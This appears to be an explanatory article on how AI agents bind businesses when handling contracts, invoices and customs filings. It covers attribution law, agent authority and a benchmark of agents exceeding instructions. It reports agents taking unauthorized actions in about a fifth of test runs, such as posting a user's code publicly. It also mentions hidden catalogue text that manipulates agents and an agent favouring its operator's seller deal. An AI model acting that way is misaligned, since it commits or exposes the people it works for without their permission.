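# How AI agents should handle customs declarations, invoices and contracts

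## What the documents commit a business to, and what an agent does with them

Trading goods requires documents that commit a business to something. A contract sets out what the buyer and seller owe each other. The seller requests payment with an invoice, which also goes into the tax records. In a customs declaration, a business reports to a government what is crossing its border. Clerks, accountants and customs brokers (licensed professionals who file with customs for an importer) have handled this work. Some businesses now give parts of it to AI agents, which are software built on a language model that can take actions, such as filling in or sending a form, as well as write text.

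Duval, Haider and Pamulapat (2026), in *Will AI Kill the Single Window?*, write that at the border such an agent could extract data from commercial documents, draft the declaration, check that the documents agree with one another, spot a missing certificate, query tariff databases and route the result to the right agencies. Most of this has yet to happen. They put AI adoption in trade facilitation below 15% across the economies in a 2026 Asia-Pacific survey. Private-sector participants at a UN colloquium in January 2026 argued that AI could prepare customs declarations more accurately than people do by hand, according to *Preparatory work on enabling end-to-end trade digitalization and paperless trade* (2026), a note from UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission. The note gives no figures for this. The participants had also encountered statutes that require filing by a "person".

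### Three documents from one purchase

Suppose a US importer buys 2,000 desk lamps from a foreign supplier at $12 each, or $24,000 in all, and uses an AI agent to handle the paperwork.

The purchase begins with a contract, in which the supplier promises to deliver the lamps and the importer promises to pay for them. These promises generally become binding once one side accepts the other's offer, and for an ordinary sale an email can be enough. After that, neither side can withdraw just because it has changed its mind. If the agent accepts an offer of 20,000 lamps by mistake, the importer needs the supplier's agreement or a legal ground for getting out of the contract, so it may remain bound.

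Then comes the supplier's invoice for $24,000. An invoice does not normally create the debt, which comes from the contract and the delivery, so a wrong total does not by itself make the buyer owe the wrong sum. But people and systems act on it. The due date often runs from the invoice date, the buyer's accounts department pays against it, and in countries with value added tax the seller reports tax from it while the buyer uses it to reclaim tax. (Where the invoice is a data file, the law may look to the data and not to the printed-looking page that a person sees.)

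When goods are imported, the invoice also serves as evidence. Section 1485 of the U.S. Code's title on customs duties requires the importer of record, the party responsible for the entry, to swear that the invoice prices of purchased goods are true. The importer also swears that every other statement in the invoice and the entry is true and correct, and that it will produce "at once" any paper or information it receives that shows otherwise. For goods acquired other than by purchase, the importer swears to the value only to the best of its knowledge and belief. The oath on purchase prices has no such qualification, so a supplier's typing error can end up in the importer's sworn statement.

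A customs declaration is a statement to the state, which uses it to collect duty and can impose penalties if it is false. The EU's new customs code, in the text from the Council of the EU (2026), defines a customs declaration as "the act whereby a person indicates" a wish to place goods under a given customs procedure, so the form is only the way of carrying out that act. The declarant is the person who lodges the declaration in their own name, or the person in whose name someone else lodges it. The code became law on 16 September 2026, according to the official version on EUR-Lex (2026). Its changes take effect gradually from 21 September, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches customs overhaul with new data hub and single entry point* (2026).

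The United States splits the filing in two. *Entry of Merchandise*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of the federal regulations), defines the "entry" as the data needed to release the goods from customs custody and the "entry summary" as the further data customs needs to assess duty and collect statistics. The importer declares the goods' value, their classification (a code from the tariff schedule) and the rate of duty for that code. Section 1484 of the U.S. Code's *Customs Duties* title requires "reasonable care" in doing so. It also requires the importer or its agent to certify that each electronic transmission is true and correct to the best of their knowledge and belief, and it makes the transmission as binding as a signed document. Under the eCFR's *Declaration of entry*, the oath from section 1485 also goes on the entry summary.

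For goods that come by sea, the duty accrues when the ship arrives in port intending to unload, not when the entry is filed. Under the eCFR, the duty is a personal debt of the importer, and as a rule only payment in full discharges it. The importer still owes it if a broker took the money and failed to pass it on, or if a misreading of the law let the goods through without payment. The entry summary is therefore the importer's account of a debt that already exists, and an agent that enters too low a rate misstates the debt without reducing it.

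### Where legal effect begins

An agent follows much the same steps for each type of document. It reads the source material, extracts the facts, drafts the document or fills in its fields, signs it where the law or the other party requires a signature, and submits it. Later it may have to amend or withdraw the document. The commit step is the action that gives the document its effect, whether signing, sending or filing.

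| Action | Contract | Invoice that the business issues | US entry summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read, extract | No effect | No effect | No effect on the filing, but a paper that contradicts a sworn figure triggers the duty to produce it |
| Draft, fill in | No effect while the draft stays in the business | No effect while the draft stays in the business | No effect while the draft stays in the business |
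| Sign | Often the commit step, together with delivery to the other side | Seldom necessary | Certification accompanies the electronic transmission |
| Submit | An offer lets the other side close the deal; an acceptance closes it | Commit step: the demand is made, and payment and tax dates may start to run | Commit step, if it is a filing with estimated duties |
| Amend, withdraw | An offer can usually be withdrawn before acceptance; a contract needs the other side's consent or a legal ground | A credit note or a corrected invoice; money already paid has to come back from whoever has it | A correction within a deadline, then only a protest |

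Most of what an agent does with these documents is easy to undo. A wrong tariff code in a draft takes seconds to fix, and no one outside the business sees it. Reading is a partial exception, because what the agent reads can oblige the importer to act. Suppose the supplier writes, a week after the filing, that the true price was $13. The importer has sworn to produce that letter at once, so if the agent just files it under "supplier correspondence", the importer is in breach of its oath even though the agent has sent nothing.

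The word "submit" needs care in US customs work. In the eCFR, "submission" of an entry summary is voluntary delivery for preliminary review. "Filing" is delivery of the summary together with the deposit of estimated duties. An importer who means to file the summary at the time of entry may send it for that review before the goods arrive, under the eCFR's *Time for filing or submission for preliminary review*. The same data can therefore go to the same agency once as a rehearsal and once for real. An agent whose tool has a single function called "submit" may be unable to tell from the name which of these it is about to do. (Whoever builds the tool can tell, and should give the functions different names.)

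An entry can also take legal effect some time after it is sent. Under the eCFR's *Time of entry*, customs does not treat an entry as filed until the goods have arrived within the port limits, however early the data went in. If the importer files the entry documents without a summary, the time of entry is normally when a customs officer authorises release. If the summary also serves as the entry, it is normally when the importer files that summary in proper form with the estimated duties. A mistake caught after the data is sent but before the goods arrive is therefore not yet part of a filed entry.

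After filing, the importer can still correct the summary under U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) rules. A July 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) gives the current terms for a "post-summary correction". The importer must send it within 300 days of the date of entry or at least 15 days before the scheduled liquidation (the final calculation of duty on the entry), whichever is earlier, with exceptions where CBP has extended or suspended liquidation. The correction replaces all the data in the original summary. It can make an ordinary change of tariff code, but it cannot change the importer of record, the port of entry, the date of entry or about a dozen other items.

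A correction replaces the earlier data, but an importer that filed its summary late still owes any resulting liquidated damages, a sum set in advance for that kind of breach. Once the entry is set for the weekly liquidation cycle, the importer can amend it further only by filing a protest, according to CBP guidance.

The EU code of 2013, which the new regulation repeals, has a similar provision in Article 173, *Amendment of a customs declaration* (2013). The declarant can apply to amend particulars after customs has accepted the declaration, but cannot amend it to cover different goods.

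Software people and customs people read the terms "schema" and "validation" differently. A schema is the formal description of a document's fields, including the data type and values each field permits. Validation is an automatic check of a document against its schema and some logical rules. Under the definition in the Federal Register notice, US customs gives an entry summary "accepted" status when it has passed all technical edits and validations. A summary with the wrong tariff code can pass if the code exists and the arithmetic is right, so acceptance does not establish that the contents are true. An agent that takes "accepted" to mean "correct" will stop checking for content errors like this one just when the importer has become answerable for what it filed.

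### Two meanings of "agent"

The word "agent" has different meanings in computing and law, and both appear in this work, sometimes in the same sentence. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares the two. In computing, an agent is a system that pursues an objective by changing its surroundings. In law, agency is a relationship between persons. The principal, which may be a person or a business, and the agent both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under its control. Software cannot enter into such an agreement or be fined by a court.

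Authority is what the principal has allowed the agent to do. It is usually a little broader than the instructions, since nobody can spell out everything. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a principal wants a document delivered by 10 a.m. and allows up to $100 for it. The agent chooses a $95 carrier over a $75 one because the less expensive carrier has been unreliable. That is probably within its authority, which includes what the agent reasonably understands the task to need. If the agent spends $150, it has gone beyond its authority, and a human agent may have to pay the extra $50 personally. A software agent has no money of its own, so some person or company has to pay instead.

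AI agents also differ from human agents in loyalty. A human agent has a duty to act for the principal's benefit, which software does not have. Riedl and Desai imagine an AI agent that finds an item at $425 and at $450 and buys it at $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did that would have breached this duty. With the AI agent, the buyer has no such protection and may never learn that the lower price existed.

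An agent with a login for the customs system can file any entry the system accepts, including entries that nobody at the importer wanted, but it may file only what its principal has permitted. When an agent files something without that permission, the law needs a rule of attribution, which treats an act done by software as the act of a particular person. These rules differ between countries and between kinds of document.

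US customs law uses "agent" in the legal sense. Section 1484 of the U.S. Code lets an importer enter goods through an agent whom it has authorised in writing. Under section 1485, a company officer can make the sworn declaration, and so can any person who knows the facts and has the company's specific authorisation. An AI agent is not a person, so giving it a password does not qualify it for either role, but it can prepare everything that such a person certifies.

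### The lamps at the border

The importer's AI agent has the $24,000 invoice for the 2,000 lamps, at $12 each, and has to enter a tariff code. Two codes seem possible. If one carries a duty of 3% and the other 8% (both rates are invented), the importer would owe $720 under the first code and $1,920 under the second, a difference of $1,200.

The agent has to decide whether it may act on this document at all, what the tariff field means for lamps like these, whether to stop and ask a person, and, once the field has a code, whether to take the commit step and file.

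## Working out who is bound by the agent's act

Suppose the importer's agent orders 20,000 lamps instead of 2,000, for a total of $240,000, and the supplier starts making them. Since the agent cannot pay, the importer, the supplier or the company that sold the software will bear the loss. A court would first decide whose act the order was, which is called attribution. It would then decide what follows from the act, including whether the importer can get out of the contract because the order was a mistake. Arguments about AI agents often treat these two questions as one.

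### The UN model law

The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which UNCITRAL adopted in July 2024, contains the fullest rules on attribution. A model law is a template for national legislation and has legal force only where a legislature has enacted it. UNCITRAL (2025) published it with a *Guide to Enactment* that explains the purpose of each article.

The Model Law applies to an "automated system", meaning a computer system that can act without a person having to review or intervene. A system still qualifies if someone does review its work. The definition also covers systems, such as language models, that can give different outputs for the same input. The drafters avoided the word "autonomous" because it might imply that software has a will of its own.

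Under article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract on the "sole ground" that no person reviewed the steps that formed it. The same protection covers single actions, such as an offer or a notice. Other grounds survive. If the importer's standing agreement with the supplier requires a human buyer to sign every order above $50,000, the agent's $240,000 order can still fail for want of that signature. (Article 6 protects contracts written in computer code, and terms that follow a changing figure such as a market price, in much the same way.)

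Article 7 deals with attribution. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose act something was, that procedure governs, whether it is in a framework contract or in the rules of a platform both have joined. If they have not agreed on one, Article 7 attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". In the Guide, UNCITRAL describes this as the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively. Relevant facts include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who stood to benefit and how the parties had dealt with each other before. The user need not know about the particular action, and being surprised by the outcome is not enough to avoid attribution. The order for 20,000 lamps is the importer's act because the importer deployed the agent, set it to buy lamps and would have received them.

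Sometimes the user is acting for someone else. If a purchasing firm runs the AI agent for the importer, article 7 may attribute the agent's act to the purchasing firm. The ordinary law of agency, which the Model Law does not change, then determines whether the firm has bound the importer.

The drafters started from the principle that a business using an automated system bears the risk of what the system produces. Article 8, which is optional, softens this by stopping the other party from relying on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or ought to have known, that the user did not expect it. The article covers surprising results from a system that works as designed, as well as programming errors, transmission errors and interference by third parties. The parties can agree to exclude it.

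Four invented versions of the lamp order show how the conditions work together. In each, the order is the importer's act under article 7.

| Facts | Could the importer reasonably have expected the order? | Should the supplier have known it was unexpected? | Likely result under article 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The importer has bought 2,000 lamps every quarter for three years; an order for 20,000 arrives | No | Yes, from the past orders | The supplier cannot rely on the order |
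| First order from a new customer, and 20,000 is a normal wholesale quantity | No | No | The supplier can rely on it |
| The importer told the agent to "make sure we don't run out before the holidays", and the agent ordered 3,000 | Yes | Does not matter | The supplier can rely on it |
| The supplier hid text in its online catalogue that makes AI agents add a zero to the quantity | No | Yes, the supplier caused it | The supplier cannot rely on the order |

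In the second row, neither business did anything wrong and the importer pays. The result in the first row could change if the agent had misread a quantity the month before and the importer had kept using it without fixing the problem. The importer would then find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected another misreading. The article does not specify who has to prove what, so national rules of evidence decide that.

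Article 9 preserves any duty under other law to disclose information about an automated system. Under article 10, a business that breaks a legal rule or a contract cannot escape the consequences merely because it used an automated system, unless another law allows it.

### Who has enacted it

No state appears to have enacted the Model Law. UNCITRAL's (2026) overview of enactments, dated 1 September 2026, has no column for it. According to UNCITRAL's (2026) review of 2025 activities, the model laws that countries enacted that year dealt with transferable records, cross-border insolvency and electronic commerce. Neither document states that no country has enacted the Model Law, and a state may have copied an article into a statute without notifying the UN.

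Most countries with legislation on the subject work from older texts. According to UNCITRAL, the 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce has influenced legislation in 88 states. The Model Law attributes a message to a business if the message came from a system that the business, or someone acting for it, programmed to operate automatically. This rule suits a company with its own ordering program better than an importer renting an AI agent that a software company built for thousands of customers. A 2005 UN convention on electronic communications protects contracts that automated systems make without human review, but it has no attribution rule. The 2024 text bases attribution on using the system instead of programming it. Kern argues in *From Code to Consent* that the older instruments do not deal adequately with AI's autonomy, and the change of wording supports that view on this point.

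Some legislators still use the older approach. In *The Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026*, the Parliament of Mauritius protected contracts made by "automated message systems" in wording that follows the 2005 convention. The act adds no rule on whose act the system's message is, and it takes effect only on a date that the government has to proclaim. The Commonwealth has published a model law on digital trade, which, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, aims to help member states adopt the newer UN texts.

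### United States: "legally attributable"

American businesses have had rules for this since 1999, when the Uniform Law Commission, a body that drafts statutes for the states, finished the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). Every state except New York has adopted it. UETA applies where both parties have agreed to deal electronically, and a court can infer that agreement from their behavior. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts an action or responds to one without a person's review, using "agent" in the computing sense.

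Section 14 of UETA allows electronic agents to form a contract with each other even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. According to the official comment, the intention needed for a contract "flows from the programming and use of the machine". Under Section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, which a party can prove in any manner, for example by showing that a security procedure worked. The comment treats the actions of a person's electronic agent as the person's own. UETA also treats the record's effect as a separate question, which depends on the circumstances and any agreement between the parties.

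The drafters also considered software that might learn from experience and rewrite its own instructions. They expected that courts could read the definition of "electronic agent" to cover such software. Under that reading, an order from a language model can bind its user just as an order from a 1999 purchasing program could.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 covers transactions in interstate or foreign commerce, which includes the lamps. Under the Act, a court may not deny effect to a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress did not define that phrase, so a court has to find the test in section 9 of UETA or in the common law of the state concerned.

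For an importer that set up its own purchasing agent, the answer is easy. Other cases are harder:

- An employee connects an AI agent to the company's supplier account without permission.
- A thief uses the agent's credentials.
- A marketplace runs one agent that serves buyer and seller alike.
- The agent goes beyond its instructions, and the court has to decide whether that breaks the link to the user or matters only at the second step.

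In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a federal appeals court held an insurer to a lapsed car policy that its computer had reinstated after the driver's accident. It reasoned that a computer acts on the information and directions people give it. That reasoning is weaker for a language model, since nobody wrote a rule that produced this particular order. To reach the same result today, a court would have to rely on the other half of UETA's phrase, the *use* of the machine.

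Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the plaintiff's harm autonomously. The defendant can still contest causation and foreseeability, and can still show that someone else was at fault. The section does not make anyone a party to a contract, so if the supplier sues for the price of 20,000 lamps, it still needs to show that the importer accepted the deal.

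### England, and what outsiders may assume

English law reaches a similar result without a special statute. Its courts judge agreement objectively, by what a reasonable person in the other party's position would have understood. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), Lord Denning said that the owner of a car park made an offer by holding out its ticket machine as ready to take money. In *Software Solutions Partners v HMRC* (2007), the High Court accepted that an automated system could conclude insurance contracts that bound the insurers, with no human involved at the time. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, concluded in 2021 that existing law could accommodate contracts that run on code.

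English and American law also recognize apparent authority, which protects an outsider who reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for a business, as long as the belief comes from the business's own conduct. Suppose a company has paid for every order its purchasing manager placed for years, then secretly limits the manager to $30,000. If the manager signs for $40,000 with a supplier who doesn't know about the limit, the company is probably bound, though it may have a claim against the manager.

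Strictly, the doctrine of apparent authority concerns agents who are persons. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) describes computer programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them. A court can still ask the same question about software: what did the business lead the supplier to believe? If an importer has given its AI agent a company email address and honoured twelve of its orders, a private limit in the agent's instructions will give the importer little protection against a supplier who never saw it.

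An AI agent's claims about its own authority may bind its user where an employee's would not. A human agent cannot create apparent authority just by claiming to have it, because the other party's belief in that authority has to come from the principal. But if software is only a tool, its messages are arguably the principal's own statements. When an AI agent writes "I am authorised to approve orders up to $500,000", the supplier can argue that the importer itself wrote it. It is uncertain whether courts will accept this argument, and an importer would do well to stop its agent from making such claims.

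### Consumers and their digital assistants

The European Law Institute (ELI), an association of lawyers and academics, issued model rules in 2025 for "digital assistants" that make contracts for consumers. Like the UN text, they begin by attributing the assistant's acts to the person who uses it, but they also address the company that supplies it. For example, a consumer should be able to set the assistant's limits and stop it, and should learn of conflicts of interest that might affect what it buys.

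The ELI rules are proposals, not legislation, and they would not protect the lamp importer, which is a business. They are still relevant to the reason for holding users to what their software does, which is that users control it. A user who cannot set a limit and stop the software lacks real control and bears the risk of someone else's design.

### What *Moffatt v. Air Canada* decided

In February 2024, the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case about an answer from the airline's chatbot. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It answered that a passenger could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days after the ticket was issued, but it linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, flew and then applied for the reduced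 fare, which the airline refused.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there. A customer had no reason to know that one page was more accurate than another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

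The customer in *Moffatt* won on negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed the customer a duty of care and gave inaccurate information without taking reasonable care, and the customer relied on it and lost money. The tribunal did not hold that the chatbot had made an offer or changed the fare contract, and it heard no evidence of how the chatbot worked. It is also a small-claims body whose decisions do not bind other courts. *Moffatt* is therefore decent support for the view that a company is responsible for what its software tells customers, but only an analogy for an agent that orders lamps by itself.

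### Can a vague instruction supply intent?

All these rules hold the user to the agent's act because the user chose to use the agent. Some lawyers think that choice is enough. Eliza Mik defended a version of this view in *From Automation to Autonomy: Some Non-existent Problems in Contract Law* (2020). The user picks the tool, gives it a task and keeps the gains. The supplier sees only an order from the importer's account and cannot inspect the instructions behind it. If the supplier's rights depended on what a person at the importer had in mind, it would have to telephone the importer before filling any order, and there would be little point in automating.

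The opposing argument is that the parties to a contract are supposed to have agreed to its terms, and a manager who types "keep us stocked" has no view about buying 20,000 lamps or sending disputes to a court abroad. The owner of a ticket machine decided what it would sell and at what price, but nobody made those decisions for the AI agent. In *Algorithmic Contracts* (2017), Lauren Henry Scholz argued that contract law has particular trouble where an opaque algorithm chooses the terms, and proposed treating such an algorithm as a "constructive agent" of the company instead of a tool. UNCITRAL acknowledges in the Guide that advances in AI have revived the question of whether unpredictable outputs can express a user's will.

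Defenders of the strict rule reply that vague instructions have always bound the people who give them. An owner who tells a manager to "run the shop" must pay for stock the owner never thought about. The owner only needs to intend to be bound by what the manager agrees to in running the shop.

The critics answer that the manager understood the order and meant to place it, so at least one person understood and intended the deal. If the supplier uses software too, there may be no such person on either side.

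That is a fair description of what is missing, but a rule that lets the user out for this reason would leave the supplier with the risk of a falling price and never the benefit of a rising one. Suppose the importer discovers the order for 20,000 lamps and says nothing. If the market price rises to $14, the importer takes delivery and is $40,000 better off. If the price falls to $10, the importer says that nobody intended the order and buys elsewhere. A court could try to prevent this by requiring prompt notice, but the supplier would still have no firm order until the importer had looked at it.

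The objection has more force at the second step. A supplier who can see that an order makes no sense, or who slips an outlandish clause into a form that only software will read, has a poor claim to certainty. *Thornton* also supports this. The car park lost because it had not given the customer fair notice of its exclusion of liability for injury before the contract was made. It is unclear whether an AI agent that processes every line of a supplier's terms gives its user "notice" of all of them. UNCITRAL's working group considered adding a rule on how to determine a user's state of mind, perhaps by looking at how the user had set up the system and put it into operation. The Commission left that rule out, so judges will have to decide the question case by case.

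In the remaining cases, neither side knew that anything was wrong, so an innocent party has to bear the loss. The stronger argument is for putting it on the user, who could easily have capped the order size. This is also the starting point of the Model Law and UETA. Blaming the AI is unlikely to help the importer, whose better arguments are about mistake and what the supplier knew.

### What these rules leave open

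The Model Law covers making and performing contracts, not the importer's statements to customs or the tax authorities. Those statements fall under separate statutes, which the importer and its supplier cannot change by agreement. If the agent enters the wrong tariff code, the importer cannot use article 8 to argue that customs should have noticed that the code was odd.

That boundary may shift a little. In a May 2026 note on merging its electronic commerce texts, the secretariat of UNCITRAL (2026) suggested that the attribution rule could also serve as a default for messages from automated systems outside contracts. The proposed scope would include trade-related services, which may cover dealings with a customs authority's single window (one portal for all the agencies at a border). But the draft preserves the legal consequences of false or incomplete statements under other law. So even if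 states adopted the rule to identify whose message it was, customs law would still determine who may file and what the penalty is.

The Model Law also does not affect any claim the user has against the company that supplied the software. Suppose the importer has to pay $216,000 for the 18,000 lamps it did not want and can resell them for $150,000, a loss of $66,000. If the software contract caps the supplier's liability at a year's fees of $6,000, and the cap is enforceable, the importer recovers at most $6,000 even if the software was plainly defective. California's section 1714.46 would stop the supplier from blaming the AI's autonomy for a harm, but it does not invalidate a cap in a contract between two businesses.

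### Designing for attribution

Each time the agent acts, it should name the legal person it is acting for. A corporate group may have a trading company, an importing company and a service company that runs the software, and an order from "the purchasing assistant" could have come from any of them. The agent's account, signing key and messages should all identify the same company. The business should also record who deployed the agent and for what task, because a court applying article 7 would look at those facts.

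With regular partners, it makes sense to agree on an attribution procedure in advance. The importer and the lamp supplier might agree that an order counts as the importer's only if it carries a certain digital signature, and that an order above $50,000 also needs confirmation from a named person. Under these terms, the order for $240,000 would have had no effect until that person confirmed it. A clause under which every message with a valid key binds the importer would probably also cover messages from a thief with a stolen key, so the procedure needs a way to cancel a key and a rule for orders that arrive before the cancellation. Standard wording may come. In July 2026 UNCITRAL told its secretariat to work with the ELI and others on model terms for automated contracting, according to ICLRC's *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026), an account by observers at the session.

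The supplier also needs to know the agent's limits. A $30,000 cap that appears only in the agent's instructions may stop the agent from placing a larger order, but if the agent places one anyway, the cap does little to help the importer dispute the order. If the importer has told the supplier about the cap in writing, the supplier can no longer claim it reasonably believed the agent could go higher, and it would also have trouble under article 8. A person at the importer should send the notice through a separate channel, so that the agent cannot contradict it in a later message.

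## Setting the agent's authority before it starts

An importer can tell its supplier about a $30,000 limit only if someone at the importer has set one, and often nobody has. For example, a manager might connect an AI agent to the company's email and ordering system and type "handle the lamp reorder". That instruction leaves open whether the agent may place the order or only prepare it, so the agent has to assume one or the other.

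For documents that bind the business, the agent should assume that it may do all the preparation, but may sign, send or file them only if someone entitled to decide has told it to. It can read past orders, fill in the form and run the automatic checks, then hand the draft to a person.

### What silence permits

Even a narrow default has to allow steps that nobody mentioned. Lawyers call the authority to take these steps implied authority, and the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* extends it to acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. An agent told to prepare a customs declaration can open the invoice, search the tariff schedule and save a draft without asking.

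Whether signing is also "incidental" depends a good deal on the verb in the instruction. In *Hamer v Sharp* (1874), an owner had asked an estate agent to find a buyer for a property, and an English court held that this did not entitle the agent to sign a contract of sale. In *Rosenbaum v Belson* (1900), the owner had told the agent to sell, and the court held that this included authority to sign. "Get the reorder ready" is like an instruction to find a buyer. "Order 2,000 lamps from our usual supplier at $12" is like an instruction to sell, and a manager who typed it would reasonably expect the agent to place the order without asking for permission. "Handle the reorder" could mean either, so the agent should prepare the order and ask once whether to place it.

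A change in circumstances can also make an agent's authority unclear when it had seemed clear. Riedl and Desai mention a real shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. They also imagine an agent buying groceries just after an outbreak of bird flu. The instruction to get the best price is obviously implied, but it doesn't settle whether the agent should pay triple or buy no eggs. If lamps have gone from $12 to $19 since the manager wrote the instruction, the agent should not assume that the instruction still covers them.

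### What the narrow default costs

Waiting for a person to check an order costs money. Suppose the agent has an order for 2,000 lamps ready at 6 p.m. on Friday, the supplier's price of $12 per lamp expires that night, and nobody looks at the order until Monday, when the price is $12.40. The delay has cost $800. On the earlier figures, the mistaken order for 20,000 lamps cost the importer $66,000. If a person's check would reliably catch that mistake, the $800 delay is worth it when the chance of the mistake is above about 1.2%.

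A spending limit reduces the value of reviewing each order. If the ordering system rejects anything above $200, one bad order can lose at most about $200. A review that costs $10 of someone's time is then worthwhile only if the agent would otherwise waste the full amount on more than one order in 20. The narrow default is therefore right for an agent with no instructions, but it shouldn't be the permanent policy for routine purchases such as light bulbs.

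Requiring a person to approve every draft creates two further problems. First, a draft waiting for approval can miss a legal deadline, and a late US entry summary can make the importer liable for liquidated damages, so the agent has to know who should receive the draft and by when. Second, a manager who has to approve dozens of drafts a day will probably stop checking them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, warns that confirmations for trivial actions could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests".

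The reason to start with narrow authority anyway is that the importer will notice if it is too narrow. Someone will complain within a day, and the manager can widen it with a sentence. An agent with too much authority may make commitments on the company's behalf for months before anyone checks.

### Why access is not permission

Business software usually grants permissions in bundles. A login that lets the agent read last year's orders may also let it place new ones and change a supplier's bank details, because the software vendor grouped those functions under a "purchasing" role. Nobody at the importer decided that the agent should change bank details, so the agent shouldn't assume it is authorized to do everything its login allows.

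Permission to do a task also doesn't include permission to use someone else's access to do it. If an agent is allowed to order lamps and its password expires, it isn't allowed to use the manager's.

Narrow access is still worth having, since an agent without payment rights cannot pay the wrong person. Access controls can block orders above $30,000 fairly easily, but they are much worse at blocking orders for lamps the company doesn't need.

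### AuthorizationBench

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested how well AI agents stay within the scope of an instruction when nothing stops them from exceeding it. They collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions from forums, news reports, legal and policy documents, and research papers. For each case, they recorded the user's instruction, what would complete the task, and which specific actions lay outside the instruction. They rebuilt the cases as working simulations, then created 242 more by varying the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent, for a total of 286 tasks. These include 34 tasks in e-commerce, 28 in finance and 24 in legal work.

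In one task, a user asks the agent to find out why some code will not compile and lets it consult a forum. The agent reports the correct fix, but it first posts sensitive code in a forum reply from the user's account, which the user never agreed to.

The researchers designed every task so that the forbidden action was technically possible, but the agent could also finish legitimately. They did not state the boundary in any material the agent could see. A simulated user would answer questions and refuse out-of-scope requests, but only if the agent contacted it.

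They ran four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3) at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model tools and runs it step by step. That made 286 × 8 × 3 = 6,864 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the runs and agreed with a human on 97 of 100 sampled verdicts about authorization.

| Runs compared | Share with an unauthorized action |
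|---|---|
| All runs | 19.2% |
| Lowest configuration (GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort, OpenAI's harness) | 10.5% |
| Highest configuration (GLM 5.3, high effort, OpenAI's harness) | 26.6% |
| Low reasoning effort / high reasoning effort | 19.3% / 19.1% |
| Ordinary pressure / malicious injection (87 matched pairs of tasks) | 23.5% / 17.6% |
| Action did direct harm / did none (91 matched pairs) | 17.9% / 20.8% |
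| Agent consulted the user before finishing / did not | 14.0% / 21.6% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one of them. That is too strong for ordinary office work, because every task is based on a known failure and puts some pressure on the agent to repeat it. But the judge looked only for actions on the prepared list, so it missed any other overstepping, and the runs were short, at 35 turns or about five minutes. The 19.2% is best treated as an estimate for a business that gives an agent wide access and a loose instruction in an awkward situation, roughly as the manager did by typing "handle the lamp reorder".

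Agents took unauthorized actions in 19.1% of the 6,327 runs that completed the task, almost exactly the overall rate. Completing the task therefore didn't indicate that an agent had stayed within its authority. An importer that checks only whether the lamps arrived and the paperwork went through would miss these unauthorized actions.

More reasoning didn't help either. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort, the changes in rates for individual combinations of model and harness ranged from a 5.9-point drop to a 5.6-point rise, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The harness mattered for some models. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's own harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's, so a business can't rely on tests from one setup if it deploys its agent in another.

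The figure for ordinary pressure matters most to anyone who handles trade documents. Malicious injection meant planted text containing an order to overstep or a forged approval. Ordinary pressure included an old instruction that still looked current, an approved route with more steps than a shortcut, and an outsider who made an unauthorized step sound reasonable. A supplier who only wants to make a sale applies that last kind of pressure by writing "just confirm by reply and we'll sort out the paperwork later." Screening incoming mail for hidden commands would not catch that message.

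Unauthorized actions were less common in runs where the agent consulted the user, 14.0% against 21.6%, but this is only an association because the agents chose when to ask. An agent that notices it is near a boundary is probably more likely both to ask and to hold back, which could explain the difference. After Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and type of work, the odds of an unauthorized action were still 40% lower in runs with a consultation. That adjustment can't account for what the agent had noticed. The simulated user was also unusually good at the job, with a fixed intention and a ready refusal for every forbidden action. Zhang and colleagues want studies with real people before anyone treats asking as the cause. A more direct test would require the agent to ask in a randomly chosen half of the runs.

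### A mandate for the lamp agent

The importer can replace much of this guesswork with a written mandate. OpenAI suggested in the 2025 Spec that software should record an agent's scope in structured fields for the tools it may use, a cutoff time, the maximum cost, limits on each tool and any further details. A business whose agent sends documents to outsiders needs a longer list. The list below is invented and assumes the importer also resells the lamps to shops.

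| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Principal and purpose | The importing company; restocking and selling desk lamps, and the paperwork for both |
| Purchase orders | The agent may prepare and send them |
| Sales invoices | The agent may prepare and send them for goods that the warehouse has recorded as delivered |
| Supplier invoices | The agent may check them and propose payment; a finance officer pays |
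| Customs entries and entry summaries | The agent may prepare them; an officer or broker with the company's written authority certifies and files |
| Any other document | The agent may read and draft, but not sign or send |
| Counterparties | Orders go to the current lamp supplier, invoices to customers with open accounts; the agent may not add to either list |
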